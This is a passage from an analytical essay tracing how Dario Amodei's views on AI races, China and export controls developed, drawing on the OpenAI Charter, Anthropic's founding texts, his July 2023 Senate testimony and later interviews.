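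The promise addresses race dynamics by taking one competitor out of the race. Suppose two laboratories are both 18 months from AGI. Either could spend six months on safety, but it would then finish second, so neither does. If one stops competing and sends its researchers to the other, the combined project can spend the six months on safety without falling behind. This works only if no third laboratory is close behind and the laboratory that stops trusts the one that continues.

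The Charter is an unsigned OpenAI document, so it is uncertain how much of this came from Amodei. OpenAI wrote that it reflected two years of work on strategy and comments from many people inside and outside the organisation. Amodei was one of the leaders of OpenAI's safety research, and he had told Wiblin that his team spent some of its time on how to get AI organisations to cooperate. He probably contributed to the passage on races, but that is an inference.

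The wording of the promise does not rule out a Chinese project. The project has to be careful and share OpenAI's values, but there is no condition about its country or government, so a Beijing laboratory with a serious safety team could have qualified. However, "value-aligned" is vague, and OpenAI was to be the judge. The Charter also commits OpenAI to avoid enabling uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", which would have been an equally good reason to refuse help to a project controlled by the Chinese state or the American state.

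Under both the Charter and the entente strategy, therefore, an authoritarian government that wanted AGI for itself would get no help. But under the Charter OpenAI was prepared to lose the race to anybody responsible, whereas in 2024 Amodei wanted the winner to come from a particular group of countries.

But OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because arguing for safety would not be enough on its own. Amodei had described the same idea to Wiblin a year earlier as the general view at OpenAI. Anybody who accepted the whole Charter was already committed to both fearing a race and trying to be in front.

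### Behind closed doors

OpenAI at first held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and a larger model would be more dangerous. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that Amodei saw this as a reason to build one quickly. In 2019 he argued to his colleagues that OpenAI should scale up its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately.

In Hao's account, the goal was to increase OpenAI's lead time. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand of Nvidia's best chips, when researchers considered a few dozen a lot, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once for GPT-3. Some of his colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually, but he insisted, and OpenAI's other leaders backed him.

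This is closer to the entente strategy than anything he is known to have said in public at the time. The plan was to get well ahead and then use the lead to be careful. It differed from the entente strategy in that the lead would belong to one company and would come only from moving faster, since he was not proposing to hold anyone else back.

GPT-3 was meant to gain time, but it also gave rivals in the West and China a reason to start catching up, which should have been a warning. Hao reports that when OpenAI began offering access to the model in June 2020, it stirred interest in large models at Google, DeepMind and Facebook, and at Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu in China. Most of these companies committed serious money only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so OpenAI kept its lead for a while.

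Transformer, citing The New Yorker, reports that Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, privately told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Amodei has no part in Transformer's account, but it shows that the idea of racing China was present at the top of OpenAI three years before he left, and how useful it could be for raising money.

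The former colleague remembers that Amodei refused to travel to China for fear of kidnapping, which is a better clue to his own attitude. If the memory is accurate, he distrusted the Chinese state, or at least thought that an AI researcher had something to fear from it, but neither view amounts to a plan to deny China chips. Neither the story about Altman nor Hao's account of the GPT-3 decision quotes Amodei on China or any other rival state. Other documents may, since Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made many internal emails public, but some of what Amodei wrote may never come out because he had a habit of circulating memos on paper.

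### "Dario of 2017"

Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, revived the Washington remark in September 2026, after two weeks in China. In *Nathan Goes to China #3*, an episode on US-China relations, he quoted the line about technology races and said he agreed with the "Dario of 2017" on this point.

Labenz fears that AI could follow the path of nuclear technology, where the world got thousands of warheads and far fewer power plants than it should have. He thinks each increase in tension between the United States and China makes this more likely. He also sees a "better us than them" mindset at Anthropic, directed at OpenAI as much as at China, and believes it drives the company to advance AI faster than is wise. Antagonising China then makes it harder for anybody to slow down.

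He is a friendly critic who loves the first half of "Machines of Loving Grace". He has told his listeners that Anthropic sponsors his podcast, and he had made the same criticisms before the sponsorship. He accepts that export controls will help the United States keep its lead a bit longer, but he remains sceptical of them. His main reason is that he thinks it would be dangerous for the two countries' technology to diverge so far that neither could judge what the other had.

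This objection to Anthropic's policy deserves an answer on its merits, but it is weak evidence that Amodei changed his mind. The 2017 line is consistent with his reply to ChinaTalk that a lead would relieve the pressure of a race. The Charter and the GPT-3 decision support him more strongly than his own explanation does, because they date from that period. At OpenAI he worked under a policy that combined fear of a race with an effort to lead it, and he carried it out enthusiastically when he had the chance.

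The reply shows that the two views are compatible, so Amodei could have wanted an American lead over China in 2017, but it does not show that he did. When he told ChinaTalk that the wish was an old one, he added that "this is just the first time I'm talking about it". That cannot be literally true, because he had published the essay four months earlier. He may only have been speaking loosely, but since he was vague about when he first expressed the wish, his account of when he first had it is not reliable evidence.

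Amodei's remedy for races did change. In 2017 he hoped to prevent a race by befriending the other laboratories, and in 2018 OpenAI promised to join forces with a responsible rival. By 2024 he wanted to keep a rival state behind. He would explain this by distinguishing companies, which the law can bind, from states. That distinction is reasonable, and if he held it all along, his view of races stayed the same and he only applied it to a different kind of rival. But his interview with Wiblin shows no sign of it. There he hoped that whoever joined in later could be brought to cooperate too.

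His silence about China in that interview is weak evidence that in mid-2017 he was not thinking about AI mainly as a contest between states. Most of the conversation was about research and careers, and nobody asked him whether China was a threat. But a question about arms races is a natural opening for anyone who believes that democracies have to beat China, and he answered by talking about DeepMind. He may have kept quiet about China out of tact, since OpenAI's stated aim was to benefit all of humanity, or because he thought that talk of a race with China would help to start one, but these explanations are less simple.

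That fits his later account, in which he and his future co-founders first saw the national security implications in the scaling results of 2019 and 2020. In July 2017 OpenAI had about 55 employees and was teaching software to play video games. We therefore can't infer from his silence that year what he believed when he left in December 2020, after GPT-3. If he saw AI as a source of national power by then, there should be some sign of it in the plans for the company he and his colleagues founded a few weeks later.

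## Why Anthropic was founded, and whether China was a reason

Anthropic introduced itself to the public on May 28, 2021, when it announced a $124 million investment and a research plan (Anthropic, 2021). It wanted to make large AI systems more reliable, develop tools for seeing what happens inside them, and build human feedback into them. The announcement contains nothing about China, any other rival state, or an AI race.

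Eric Schmidt, one of the investors, told Big Technology that he invested in the person more than the concept, and that he had expected "a very interesting research lab". Schmidt's federal commission had by then recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, so he would have been the ideal listener if Amodei had been pitching Anthropic as a way to beat China.

Waters and Kruppa (2021), in *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*, traced the group's split from OpenAI to disagreements over the company's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion. Fortune (2023) wrote that Amodei wanted to build a more trusted model. A 2026 Wall Street Journal report, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, also describes years of quarrels over credit and control. By the end, Amodei would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and he refused to work with Greg Brockman,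 one of OpenAI's founders. In his last weeks he wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies, which sell products, with "public-good" companies, which research safety and deal with the dangers of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market.

### The case for a careful company at the frontier

The founders explain their reasons for building AI at all most clearly in two longer texts, the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022) and Anthropic's strategy statement *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023).

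The argument starts from scaling. Anthropic attributed most of GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2 to a 250-fold increase in compute, and it expected the largest training runs to grow about 1,000-fold over the next five years. The formula Amodei's group had published in 2020 predicts that a 250-fold increase cuts a model's loss by about 24 percent and a 1,000-fold increase by about 29 percent. Anthropic thought such trends supported a greater than 10 percent chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade.

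The next step in the argument is that this will happen whether or not Anthropic takes part. The company gave little argument for this claim. It wrote that it might prefer the change to take centuries but had to prepare for what it expected, not what it hoped for. It was more explicit in a later statement, which the online commenter kouteiheika quoted to mock it. There the company said that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused laboratories should be at the frontier rather than leave it to "developers less focused on safety".

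Anthropic's reason for working on large models itself, instead of studying safety only on small ones, was that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level and some safety methods work only on large models. Amodei gave the interviewer the example of a model with 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which always fails at adding two- or three-digit numbers, while one with 100 billion gets 70 or 80 percent of the sums right. The loss falls smoothly between the two sizes, so researchers could not predict the new skill from it. A dangerous ability could appear in the same way, and researchers with only the smaller model would miss it.

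Finally, a careful company at the frontier can influence the others. In 2022 Amodei said that Anthropic should set a good example and encourage other laboratories to do the same. He later told senators in his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) that the company "aims to lead by example". He came to call this a "race to the top", though the phrase appears in neither founding text. When one company adopts a safety practice, its rivals come under pressure to match it. His favourite example is Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter security as models become more dangerous. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies published similar policies within months.

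None of this requires Anthropic to be ahead. Amodei said in the 2022 interview that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models far bigger than those of other organisations, and that it was enough to be reasonably close to the best. Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research. Amodei says the company delayed the release by about six months, partly to avoid starting a race.

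That delay also exposes a weakness in the plan. OpenAI did not copy Anthropic's restraint, and the race started anyway when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Rivals may readily copy a policy document, which requires little of them, but they have good reason not to copy a delay that gives up a market. Andy Matuschak, a software researcher, objected in his notes on "Core Views" that Anthropic had not explained why other laboratories would pay attention to its safety work, or discussed the incentives that would push its own founders, investors and staff to speed up. Anthropic did acknowledge that safety research on large models might hasten dangerous technology, but it offered little beyond a promise to be careful. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than its rivals' best models.

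### Where China appears in the early texts

Anthropic's first public statements about China came from Jack Clark, the co-founder in charge of policy. He testified before a Senate committee (*Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2022) on September 29, 2022, eight days before the Biden administration announced its chip controls. The table compares his testimony with the texts about the company's purpose.

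| Text | China | Authoritarian states | American lead | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch announcement, May 2021 | No | No | No | No |
| Founders' interview, March 2022 | Once, in a list | No | No | No |
| Clark's testimony, September 2022 | At length | Only Chinese surveillance | Yes, the main subject | No |
| "Core Views", March 2023 | No | No | No | No |

In the interview, Amodei listed China, South Korea and Israel as countries that had built models the size of GPT-3 and added, "It seems like everyone has one nowadays." The interviewer then asked how Anthropic saw its place in the "global dynamics" of ever larger models and the race towards AGI. As in 2017, Amodei answered by talking about other laboratories.

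"Core Views" mentions countries only in passing. Anthropic warned that competitive races could lead "corporations or nations" to deploy untrustworthy AI, and that rapid progress could upset the balance of power between countries, but it did not suggest that any country ought to be ahead. Its plan for the worst case relied on countries acting together instead. If safety proved close to impossible, Anthropic would raise the alarm so that "the world's institutions" could prevent the development of dangerous AI. That could not work without China, and Anthropic did not discuss how to get China to take part.

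The launch announcement is so short that its omission of China means little. The omission from "Core Views" means more, because that essay runs to thousands of words, its stated purpose was to explain the company's strategy, and it came out five months after the chip controls. Anthropic may have left China out because it was writing mainly for AI researchers, or because it did not want to encourage a race between countries. But if China had been one of the main reasons for founding the company, it would be odd to leave it out of an essay about why the company exists.

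Clark told senators that the United States and China were "at roughly the same point in AI development". Huawei had publicly reproduced GPT-3 within eleven months of OpenAI's paper. Chinese teams had also written 58 percent of the top papers on re-identification, the task of recognising the same person on different security cameras. He called this capability "powerful and chilling". He wanted the United States to stay ahead by funding research, testing AI systems and giving academics access to large computers, and he did not propose denying China anything.

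The senators had called the hearing to discuss how to spend new federal money on technology, so Clark had no particular need to bring up export controls. But the hearing was about compute, and he had volunteered a good deal about China. According to the official record, the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Securing U.S. Leadership in Emerging Compute Technologies* (2024), he closed by warning that China "continues to close the gap", then told the senators that an AI had written his last few sentences.

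Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, was therefore making the lead claim in public by September 2022, two years before Amodei's essay, but he did not call for denial. He later used much stronger language, telling a House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that the United States "can win the race to build powerful AI" (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*).

### A careless company and an adversary state

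The founding texts support the company argument, that if we do not build powerful AI, a less careful company will. The entente strategy rests on the state argument, that if we do not build it, an adversary state will. Both start from the belief that abstaining would not stop anyone else and end with the conclusion that the better party should take part. They lead to different recommendations, though they are easy to confuse.

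A company that hopes to lead by example wants its rivals to keep up with its safety practices, so it publishes its safety research for anyone to use. Amodei told Big Technology that in a race to the top "it doesn't matter who wins". The entente strategy, by contrast, requires the coalition to win, and the coalition tries to keep its rivals from catching up.

The two arguments also differ on who is dangerous. Under the company argument, a reckless laboratory in California is a threat and a careful one in Beijing could be an ally, much as it could have been under the OpenAI Charter. Under the state argument, the Beijing laboratory is a threat even if its engineers are excellent, because the danger is what the Chinese government would do with an AI that worked perfectly.

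Amodei needed two further premises to get from one argument to the other: that an authoritarian government would misuse powerful AI even if the AI was safe, and that example and persuasion would not change its behaviour. Both are plausible, but neither follows from "Core Views". A person could accept everything in that essay and still favour a joint American and Chinese project.

Anyone who thinks it useless for one careful company to stop while others continue should be equally sceptical of one country stopping while another continues. This would not apply to a country so far ahead that its rivals were mostly copying it, because stopping would then slow them down too. So Anthropic's founders already had a reason to doubt that the United States should pause alone, but not yet a reason to withhold chips from China or to seek military superiority over it.

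Anyone can also make both arguments. A Chinese laboratory can decide it is more careful than Anthropic, and the Chinese government can decide it is more responsible than the American one. If every party reasons this way, they will all build AI.

Critics sometimes conflate Anthropic's race to the top with Amodei's support for export controls. After Amodei called for the controls, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it", meaning Anthropic. Amodei called this an outrageous lie. He was right that the race to the top depends on other companies taking part, but the controls he was defending are meant to keep some developers behind.

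### The plan to sell AGI, and Amodei's account in 2025

Amodei may have believed the state argument privately long before Anthropic published anything like it. The best evidence is the Wall Street Journal report's account of an episode in the autumn of 2017. Page Hedley, a policy adviser Amodei had hired, proposed that OpenAI help coordinate the AI companies and eventually bring about some kind of international regime. Brockman saw this as a way to raise money and suggested selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei thought the idea was "tantamount to treason" and considered quitting.

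Two other reports, both relaying an investigation by The New Yorker, support the outline of the story. According to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, people at OpenAI called the idea the "countries plan", and Clark, then an employee, described it as a prisoner's dilemma. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* reports that OpenAI calls the claim that it discussed playing world leaders against each other "ridiculous".

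If the story is accurate, Amodei objected to giving AGI to China seven years before his essay, and months after the 80,000 Hours interview in which he had nothing to say about Chinese ambitions. That makes his silence in the interview weaker evidence than it seemed. The word "treason" also suggests that he thought about AI in terms of national loyalty. But the reporters published the story in 2026, when Amodei was famous for opposing chip sales to China and was feuding openly with OpenAI, and either fact could have affected people's memories. Refusing to sell a finished AGI to Beijing and Moscow is also very different from planning to keep China behind. Amodei could have refused and still wanted the international regime that his own adviser was proposing.

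The incident may have added to his distrust of Brockman and so contributed indirectly to his departure three years later. The Journal does not make that connection, and it describes many other reasons for the distrust.

Amodei did not name China as a reason for founding Anthropic when he spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, although he had published the essay five months earlier and the audience cared about foreign policy. The host began by asking why he had left OpenAI. Amodei said that he and his future co-founders had seen how far scaling would go, that the models were unpredictable, and that OpenAI's leaders did not seem to take this seriously. He mentioned national security and listed use by "nation-states" among the things a developer had to get right, but he brought up China only later, when the host asked about DeepSeek.

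In March 2025 Amodei did not say that he had founded Anthropic to keep democracies ahead. This is stronger evidence that China was not a reason than the absence of that claim from the early texts, because by 2025 making it would have done him no harm and his audience would have welcomed it. He did say that he had been making his points about national security "to some people for quite a while", and that he had supported export controls "for several years". That could mean his support began shortly before the rules of October 2022, which would put him ahead of American policy, or shortly after them.

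## The Senate testimony of July 2023

Sworn testimony at least partly confirms Amodei's 2025 claim that he had supported export controls for several years. On July 25, 2023, about fifteen months before "Machines of Loving Grace", he urged a Senate subcommittee to protect America's lead in AI and to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, away from "bad actors". He did not name China, and he wanted the lead for a purpose that the essay's passage on the entente does not mention.

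The Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law held the hearing to prepare legislation on AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. Four days earlier, seven AI companies including Anthropic had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Amodei appeared with two professors who also worry about losing control of AI: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Amodei submitted a six-page written statement and delivered a shorter version aloud.

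Amodei probably sent no written answers after the hearing. Blumenthal kept the record open for two weeks so that senators could submit questions, but the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists neither questions nor replies. For the same subcommittee's May hearing, the committee printed Sam Altman's replies to four senators, so it would presumably have printed Amodei's too.

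### Why build it at all

In the written statement, Amodei asked why anyone should develop AI if it is so dangerous, and gave three answers. First, the benefits would be profound if people could manage the risks. Second, giving up the technology in the United States would hand its power, risks and moral dilemmas to "adversaries who do not share our values". Third, protecting against powerful AI often requires powerful AI, so a company at the frontier is well placed to develop safety methods and warn everyone else.

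In his answer about adversaries, Amodei made the state argument, which does not appear in "Core Views on AI Safety", an essay Anthropic had published only four months earlier. He may have adopted the argument during those months, or he may have thought it suited senators better than AI researchers.

The argument about competition with China is a reason for a country not to stop developing AI, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should exist. If Anthropic had closed in 2023, OpenAI and Google would have carried on, and the United States would have given up nothing. Amodei needed his point about safety research at the frontier to justify the company.

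Amodei also assumed that America's closest competitor in AI was an adversary. Russell, who had visited the main Chinese institutions working on AGI a month earlier, told the senators that the closest competitor was probably Britain, the home of DeepMind. He thought people slightly overstated the threat from China, whose laboratories had mostly built much worse copies of American systems. If he was right, an American halt in 2023 would have left the Chinese laboratories with less to copy. But Russell also said that China openly aimed to lead the world in AI and was probably spending more public money on it than the United States, so a long halt might well have ended as Amodei feared.

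### A forecast of two to three years

Amodei sorted the risks by when he expected them. Bias and misinformation were already present, and AI that escapes human control was further off. He most wanted to discuss the risks of the next two to three years, when AI might become good enough at science and engineering to help people cause large-scale destruction. He wrote that the same skills "could also change the balance of power between nations".

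He based the forecast on the pace of progress. By his rough measure, the power of an AI system is the product of the number of chips its developer trains it on, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplying his figures gives the yearly growth:

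Slowest case: 2 × √2 × 2 ≈ 5.7

Fastest case: 5 × 2 × 2 = 20

The product would therefore grow 32-fold in two years in the slowest case, and 8,000-fold in three years in the fastest.

These figures measure what goes into a model, and the results improve much more slowly. If better algorithms count as extra compute, the scaling law that Amodei and his colleagues published in 2020 predicts that a 32-fold increase cuts a model's error in predicting text by 16 percent, and an 8,000-fold increase cuts it by 36 percent. The law does not predict whether a model improved by that much could help a terrorist or upset the balance of power.

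Amodei had some direct evidence about the risk of terrorism. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts, studying whether AI could help with the steps in making a biological weapon that require rare expertise and can't be found on Google. Models at the time could fill in some of those steps, but incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that models two or three years later would fill in all of them. The senators had to take much of this on trust, because he only outlined the study and offered the details in private.

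He offered no such evidence about the balance of power. He gave the subject one sentence in a list of risks and did not say which nations might gain or what the United States should do about it. But Anthropic evidently took the possibility seriously. In *Frontier Model Security*, published on the day of the hearing, Anthropic (2023) wrote that future AI could "upend economic and national security affairs within and among nation-states", though it did not name any country either.

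When Amodei spoke of "bad actors" in 2023, he seems to have been thinking first of small groups with biological weapons and second of hostile governments, whereas the essay puts the governments first. But his timetable barely changed. Three years from the hearing was July 2026, and in the essay he thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026.

In his written statement, Amodei also noted that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had raised similar concerns before the Senate that March. Those concerns were about dangerous uses of AI, not a coalition, but the reference shows that Amodei was following RAND's work on AI and security well before he wrote the essay, which took the name "entente strategy" from RAND.

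### From lithography machines to stored models

Amodei's first recommendation was that the United States "secure the AI supply chain". The chain he described includes chipmaking equipment such as lithography machines, the chips developers use for training, and the trained models. He wrote that models are also vulnerable to "export" through theft or uncontrolled release.

The models belong on the list because a spy who copies a trained model gets around the controls on both machines and chips. The spy's government would still need chips to run the model, and a great many to run millions of copies, but it would not need to train the model itself.

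In this part of the recommendation, Amodei wanted the government to hold his own company and its competitors to strict cybersecurity standards. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* explains one of them, "two-party control", under which no employee has permanent access to critical systems. Anyone who needs access must give a colleague a business reason and gets it for a limited time. Anthropic was still introducing this itself. The company suggested that the government start by requiring such measures of the AI and cloud companies it buys from, which would affect most of the industry without a new law.

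Amodei didn't use the phrase "export controls", but he noted that several governments had taken steps to secure the supply chain. The American export rules of October 2022 were in force, and Japan and the Netherlands were introducing controls on chipmaking equipment that summer. Fox News interpreted his testimony as a call for limits on equipment exports, which is the natural reading.

Amodei did not say whether the existing American rules were strict enough, nor did he ask the senators to stop Nvidia from selling the H800 to Chinese customers, which was still legal. The testimony therefore shows that he agreed with compute denial nine months after it became American policy, but not that he wanted it before then or wanted stricter limits than the government did.

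Amodei thought a model could be an export, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department temporarily placed export controls on the newest models from his own company, Anthropic, as Duncan (2026) and S&P Global (2026) reported.

### Breathing room

Amodei's other two recommendations were about regulation at home. He wanted to require new models to pass rigorous safety tests before release. The most urgent tests would cover threats to national security, such as biological weapons. He also wanted public money for the science of testing, because nobody yet knew how to find everything a model could do wrong without releasing it widely.

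Amodei's three recommendations depend on one another. Supply chain policy, he wrote, would give America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies" without losing its lead. The country keeps that lead if chip controls delay a foreign rival by as long as testing delays American companies. The companies can then no longer object that safety rules would help their foreign competitors. Better research on testing ensures that the companies spend that time on tests that work.

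Amodei saw "a real possibility" that strict standards would substantially slow AI development, because AI is hard to control even when developers put safety first. He wrote that this slowdown might be necessary, but he hoped companies would instead race to be the first to meet the standards.

Amodei made this same lead-time argument to ChinaTalk in February 2025. He had put it to the Senate nineteen months earlier, so he did not invent it after the essay to reconcile his support for export controls with his earlier fear of an AI race.

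The 2023 version is also better than the one in the essay, because it includes a law that would make competing companies use some of the lead to work on safety. In the essay's passage on the entente, Amodei doesn't mention tests or a slowdown.

Amodei made two small changes to what he had written when he spoke to the senators. He left out his three answers on why anyone should build AI, including the one about adversaries, and said only that he would not have founded Anthropic if he did not believe the benefits could outweigh the risks. But he added "to adversaries" to his phrase about not "ceding our national lead". BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported the preceding phrase as "growing room", which obscures his point that the room was for regulating.

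Anthropic might have gained from Amodei's proposals, because chips were scarce in 2023 and those that Chinese companies could not buy might have gone to other buyers. Amodei told Hawley that Anthropic's relationship with Google, which had invested in the company, was mainly about getting hardware. But compulsory tests, security standards and a possible slowdown would have cost Anthropic money, and a company that only wanted to hold back its Chinese competitors would have had no need to ask for them. This does not prove that Amodei was disinterested, since established companies can sometimes afford regulation better than newcomers.

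### What he said when senators raised China

Hawley began with the supply chain recommendation and asked where most AI chips came from. Amodei said TSMC in Taiwan did much of the basic manufacturing. Hawley then asked whether the United States should limit or even ban components made in China.

Amodei replied that he didn't know a great deal about that issue and thought people should look "a little bit in the other direction", at whether the products of America's own supply chain were ending up in the wrong places. To "secure" a supply chain can mean protecting one's own supplies, and Hawley had understood it that way. Amodei's correction, which he is unlikely to have prepared, is the clearest sign in the record that he meant to deny technology to others.

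But Amodei did not say which places were the wrong ones. He then said that a company might spend millions of dollars, and someday billions, training a model, only for "some state actor or criminal or rogue organization" to steal it.

Hawley tried again, asking what would happen to AI production if the "Communist government of Beijing" successfully invaded Taiwan. Amodei said that he was no economist, but that a very large fraction of the chips passed through Taiwan at some stage and that it was a hot spot the United States should worry about. When Hawley then called for the United States to separate its supply chain from China's, Amodei neither agreed nor disagreed. He said it was "absolutely essential" to move chip manufacturing to America faster. He estimated that new factories would take perhaps five to seven years, while some of the most frightening uses of AI were two to three years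 away.

In his 2023 testimony, Amodei was already thinking in terms of a short critical period, but he applied this reasoning only to American factories. He later applied it to China, telling ChinaTalk that Chinese chipmakers would catch up too late to matter.

Later, Blumenthal asked the panel who America's competitors were, whether China was one, and whether there were rogue nations that the United States needed to bring into an international body. Russell and then Bengio replied, and Blumenthal changed the subject before Amodei answered.

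Bengio came closer to proposing a coalition than Amodei did that day. He wanted several highly secure laboratories to research defences against dangerous AI under international oversight, perhaps starting with the G7 or with the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. One of his reasons was that if a single country controlled a superhuman AI and then turned authoritarian, nobody could restrain it, whereas partners with their own laboratories could. He also thought that the allies had to agree with China on basic safety rules. The essay's coalition has a similar membership to Bengio's, but Amodei wanted it to outcompete its adversaries, and he did not discuss in that passage what it should do if a member turned authoritarian.

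Amodei was much more forthcoming about open release, which lets anyone download and run a model. When Blumenthal brought up Meta's LLaMA models, Amodei said that open source was good for most of science, that small and medium models were not seriously dangerous, and that even the largest models released so far carried fairly limited risks. However, he was worried about the next few years. A company can monitor a model on its own servers for misuse, change what it will do and cut off users, but loses these controls once it releases the model.

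Hostile governments can get a released model like anyone else, which is presumably why Amodei grouped uncontrolled release with theft in his account of the supply chain. But his answer to Blumenthal was about the general loss of control, not foreign states. Anthropic sold access to models it did not release, so limits on open release would have helped its business. Bengio had no such business and went further, proposing that governments stop companies from releasing more large models.

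At the end, Hawley asked each witness to name one or two things Congress should do immediately. Amodei chose the testing regime and asked for it quickly, with a target of 2025 or 2026. He did not mention the supply chain. Hawley had already agreed with him about that, so Amodei had little need to repeat it, but he probably would have mentioned it anyway if his main concern had been to keep China behind.

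### The testimony and the essay compared

The table compares the testimony with the essay on each of the seven claims.

| Claim | Essay, October 2024 | Testimony, July 2023 | Status in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Authoritarian states with powerful AI would be a disaster | Adversaries do not share American values, and AI could shift the balance of power | Implied |
| Lead | Democracies must be ahead when powerful AI arrives | The United States must keep its lead | Present |
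| Denial | Block or delay adversaries' access to chips and equipment | Keep equipment, chips and models from "bad actors" | Present, with no country named |
| Speed | Scale quickly | Strict tests might slow development, perhaps necessarily | Absent |
| Coalition | Democracies act together and share benefits with states that join | Several governments have acted on the supply chain | Absent |
| Military superiority | Use AI to become much stronger than any adversary | Nothing | Absent |
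| Final bargain | Isolated adversaries give up competing in return for benefits | Nothing | Absent |

Amodei only hinted at the danger claim. He never mentioned dictatorship or surveillance, which are central to the essay. Russell did, when he told the senators that about 40 of China's top 50 AI start-ups sold mainly to state security. Amodei may have meant autocracies when he spoke of adversaries, but he said only that they had different values.

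The subject of a hearing can greatly change what a witness says. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic at a Senate hearing on China, discussed the Chinese Communist Party throughout and accused it of seeking "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies. The July 2023 hearing was about how to regulate American companies and did not call for a similar focus on the Party.

But the setting does not fully explain why Amodei avoided the word "China". Jack Clark had talked about China at length at a 2022 hearing on how to spend research money. Hawley kept returning to the subject with Amodei and would have welcomed strong language. As in 2017, tact or a wish not to encourage a race may have kept Amodei quiet, or he may have thought that others knew more about China than he did. It is hard to argue that he feigned hawkish views to please Hawley.

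We can learn almost nothing from Amodei's silence on military strategy and an eventual settlement with America's adversaries, because nobody asked him about either and a subcommittee on privacy and technology was an odd place to volunteer such ideas. His silence on a coalition is slightly more informative, since allies came up repeatedly and he could have joined in when Bengio proposed working with them. However, Blumenthal never put the question to him by name.

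Amodei brought up the pace of AI himself and told the senators that a slowdown might be necessary. If he already thought that democracies had to scale quickly to stay safe, he had an obvious reason to warn them against rules that would slow American companies down, but he did not.

The testimony comes closest to contradicting the essay when it raises a possible slowdown. The two are still compatible, because a country could scale quickly to build up a lead and slow down later to use it. Amodei also risked little by mentioning a slowdown to senators who wanted to regulate, and Anthropic itself launched Claude 2 that same month. But in 2023 he wrote about a possible slowdown and left out the need for speed, while in 2024 he wrote about the need for speed and left out the slowdown. Congress had still not passed a testing law when the essay appeared.

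## What he said in interviews before and after the essay

In August 2023, weeks after Amodei had avoided the word "China" in the Senate, Dwarkesh Patel asked him on the Dwarkesh Podcast why Chinese companies had underperformed in AI, how China thought about AGI, and whether it could compete at the frontier if it stole an American company's code.

Amodei thought the United States was "substantially ahead" of China. He said Chinese companies had concentrated on products and neglected the research behind scaling, but ChatGPT had been a "starting gun" for them and they were now trying very hard to catch up. He had no real sense of how China thought about AGI, but he warned against assuming that the Communist Party's liking for stability would stop it from building it. He thought censorship might hold back consumer products for a while, but if Chinese leaders saw AI as a source of national power,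 they would do whatever worked best. He also worried about theft, and admitted that Anthropic's security could not yet stop a really determined state.

Patel had also brought up Baidu. Amodei called its California laboratory "mostly Americanized" and said he had never been to China. He made these remarks long before he told Bloomberg that his time at Baidu had not really influenced him. He did not yet have a reputation as a hawk to explain, so the remarks make his later denial more believable.

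In these answers, Amodei described China as a capable competitor with a motive to build AGI. He did not say that its form of government would make its success worse. He did not mention chips either, although he had just asked senators to secure the supply chain. When Patel asked who should control superhuman AI, Amodei suggested "some kind of government or assembly of government bodies", with a role for elected authorities. He said that if Anthropic ended up with a large part in such decisions, he would want to bring in people from around the world. This sounds more like the OpenAI Charter than a proposal for a coalition of democracies.

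But Amodei accepted the state argument in its most extreme historical case. When Patel asked whether he would have joined the Manhattan Project as a physicist, Amodei saw little choice in a war against the Nazis, since somebody would have built the bomb within about ten years anyway.

### Democracies and autocracies in 2024

By the following April, he was talking about forms of government. Ezra Klein of The New York Times asked him what would happen to the supply of AI chips if China moved against Taiwan. According to Klein's *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated* (2024), as copied on a blog, Amodei said this might be the greatest geopolitical issue of our time. He hoped that most of the chips would end up in "the U.S. and allied democratic countries".

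Klein moved on to Nvidia's share price and asked whether Anthropic could get enough chips. Amodei answered, then returned to the earlier subject without prompting. He expected a shortage of chips and electricity within a few years and called it an opportunity "to think about how democracies can lead". He found the combination of AI and authoritarianism "very frightening", both within countries and between them.

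He had also mentioned military power earlier in the interview. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy sorts models into levels of danger, and Klein asked what the fourth level would involve. Amodei said it would include models that North Korea, China or Russia could use to "greatly enhance their offensive capabilities" and gain a substantial geopolitical advantage.

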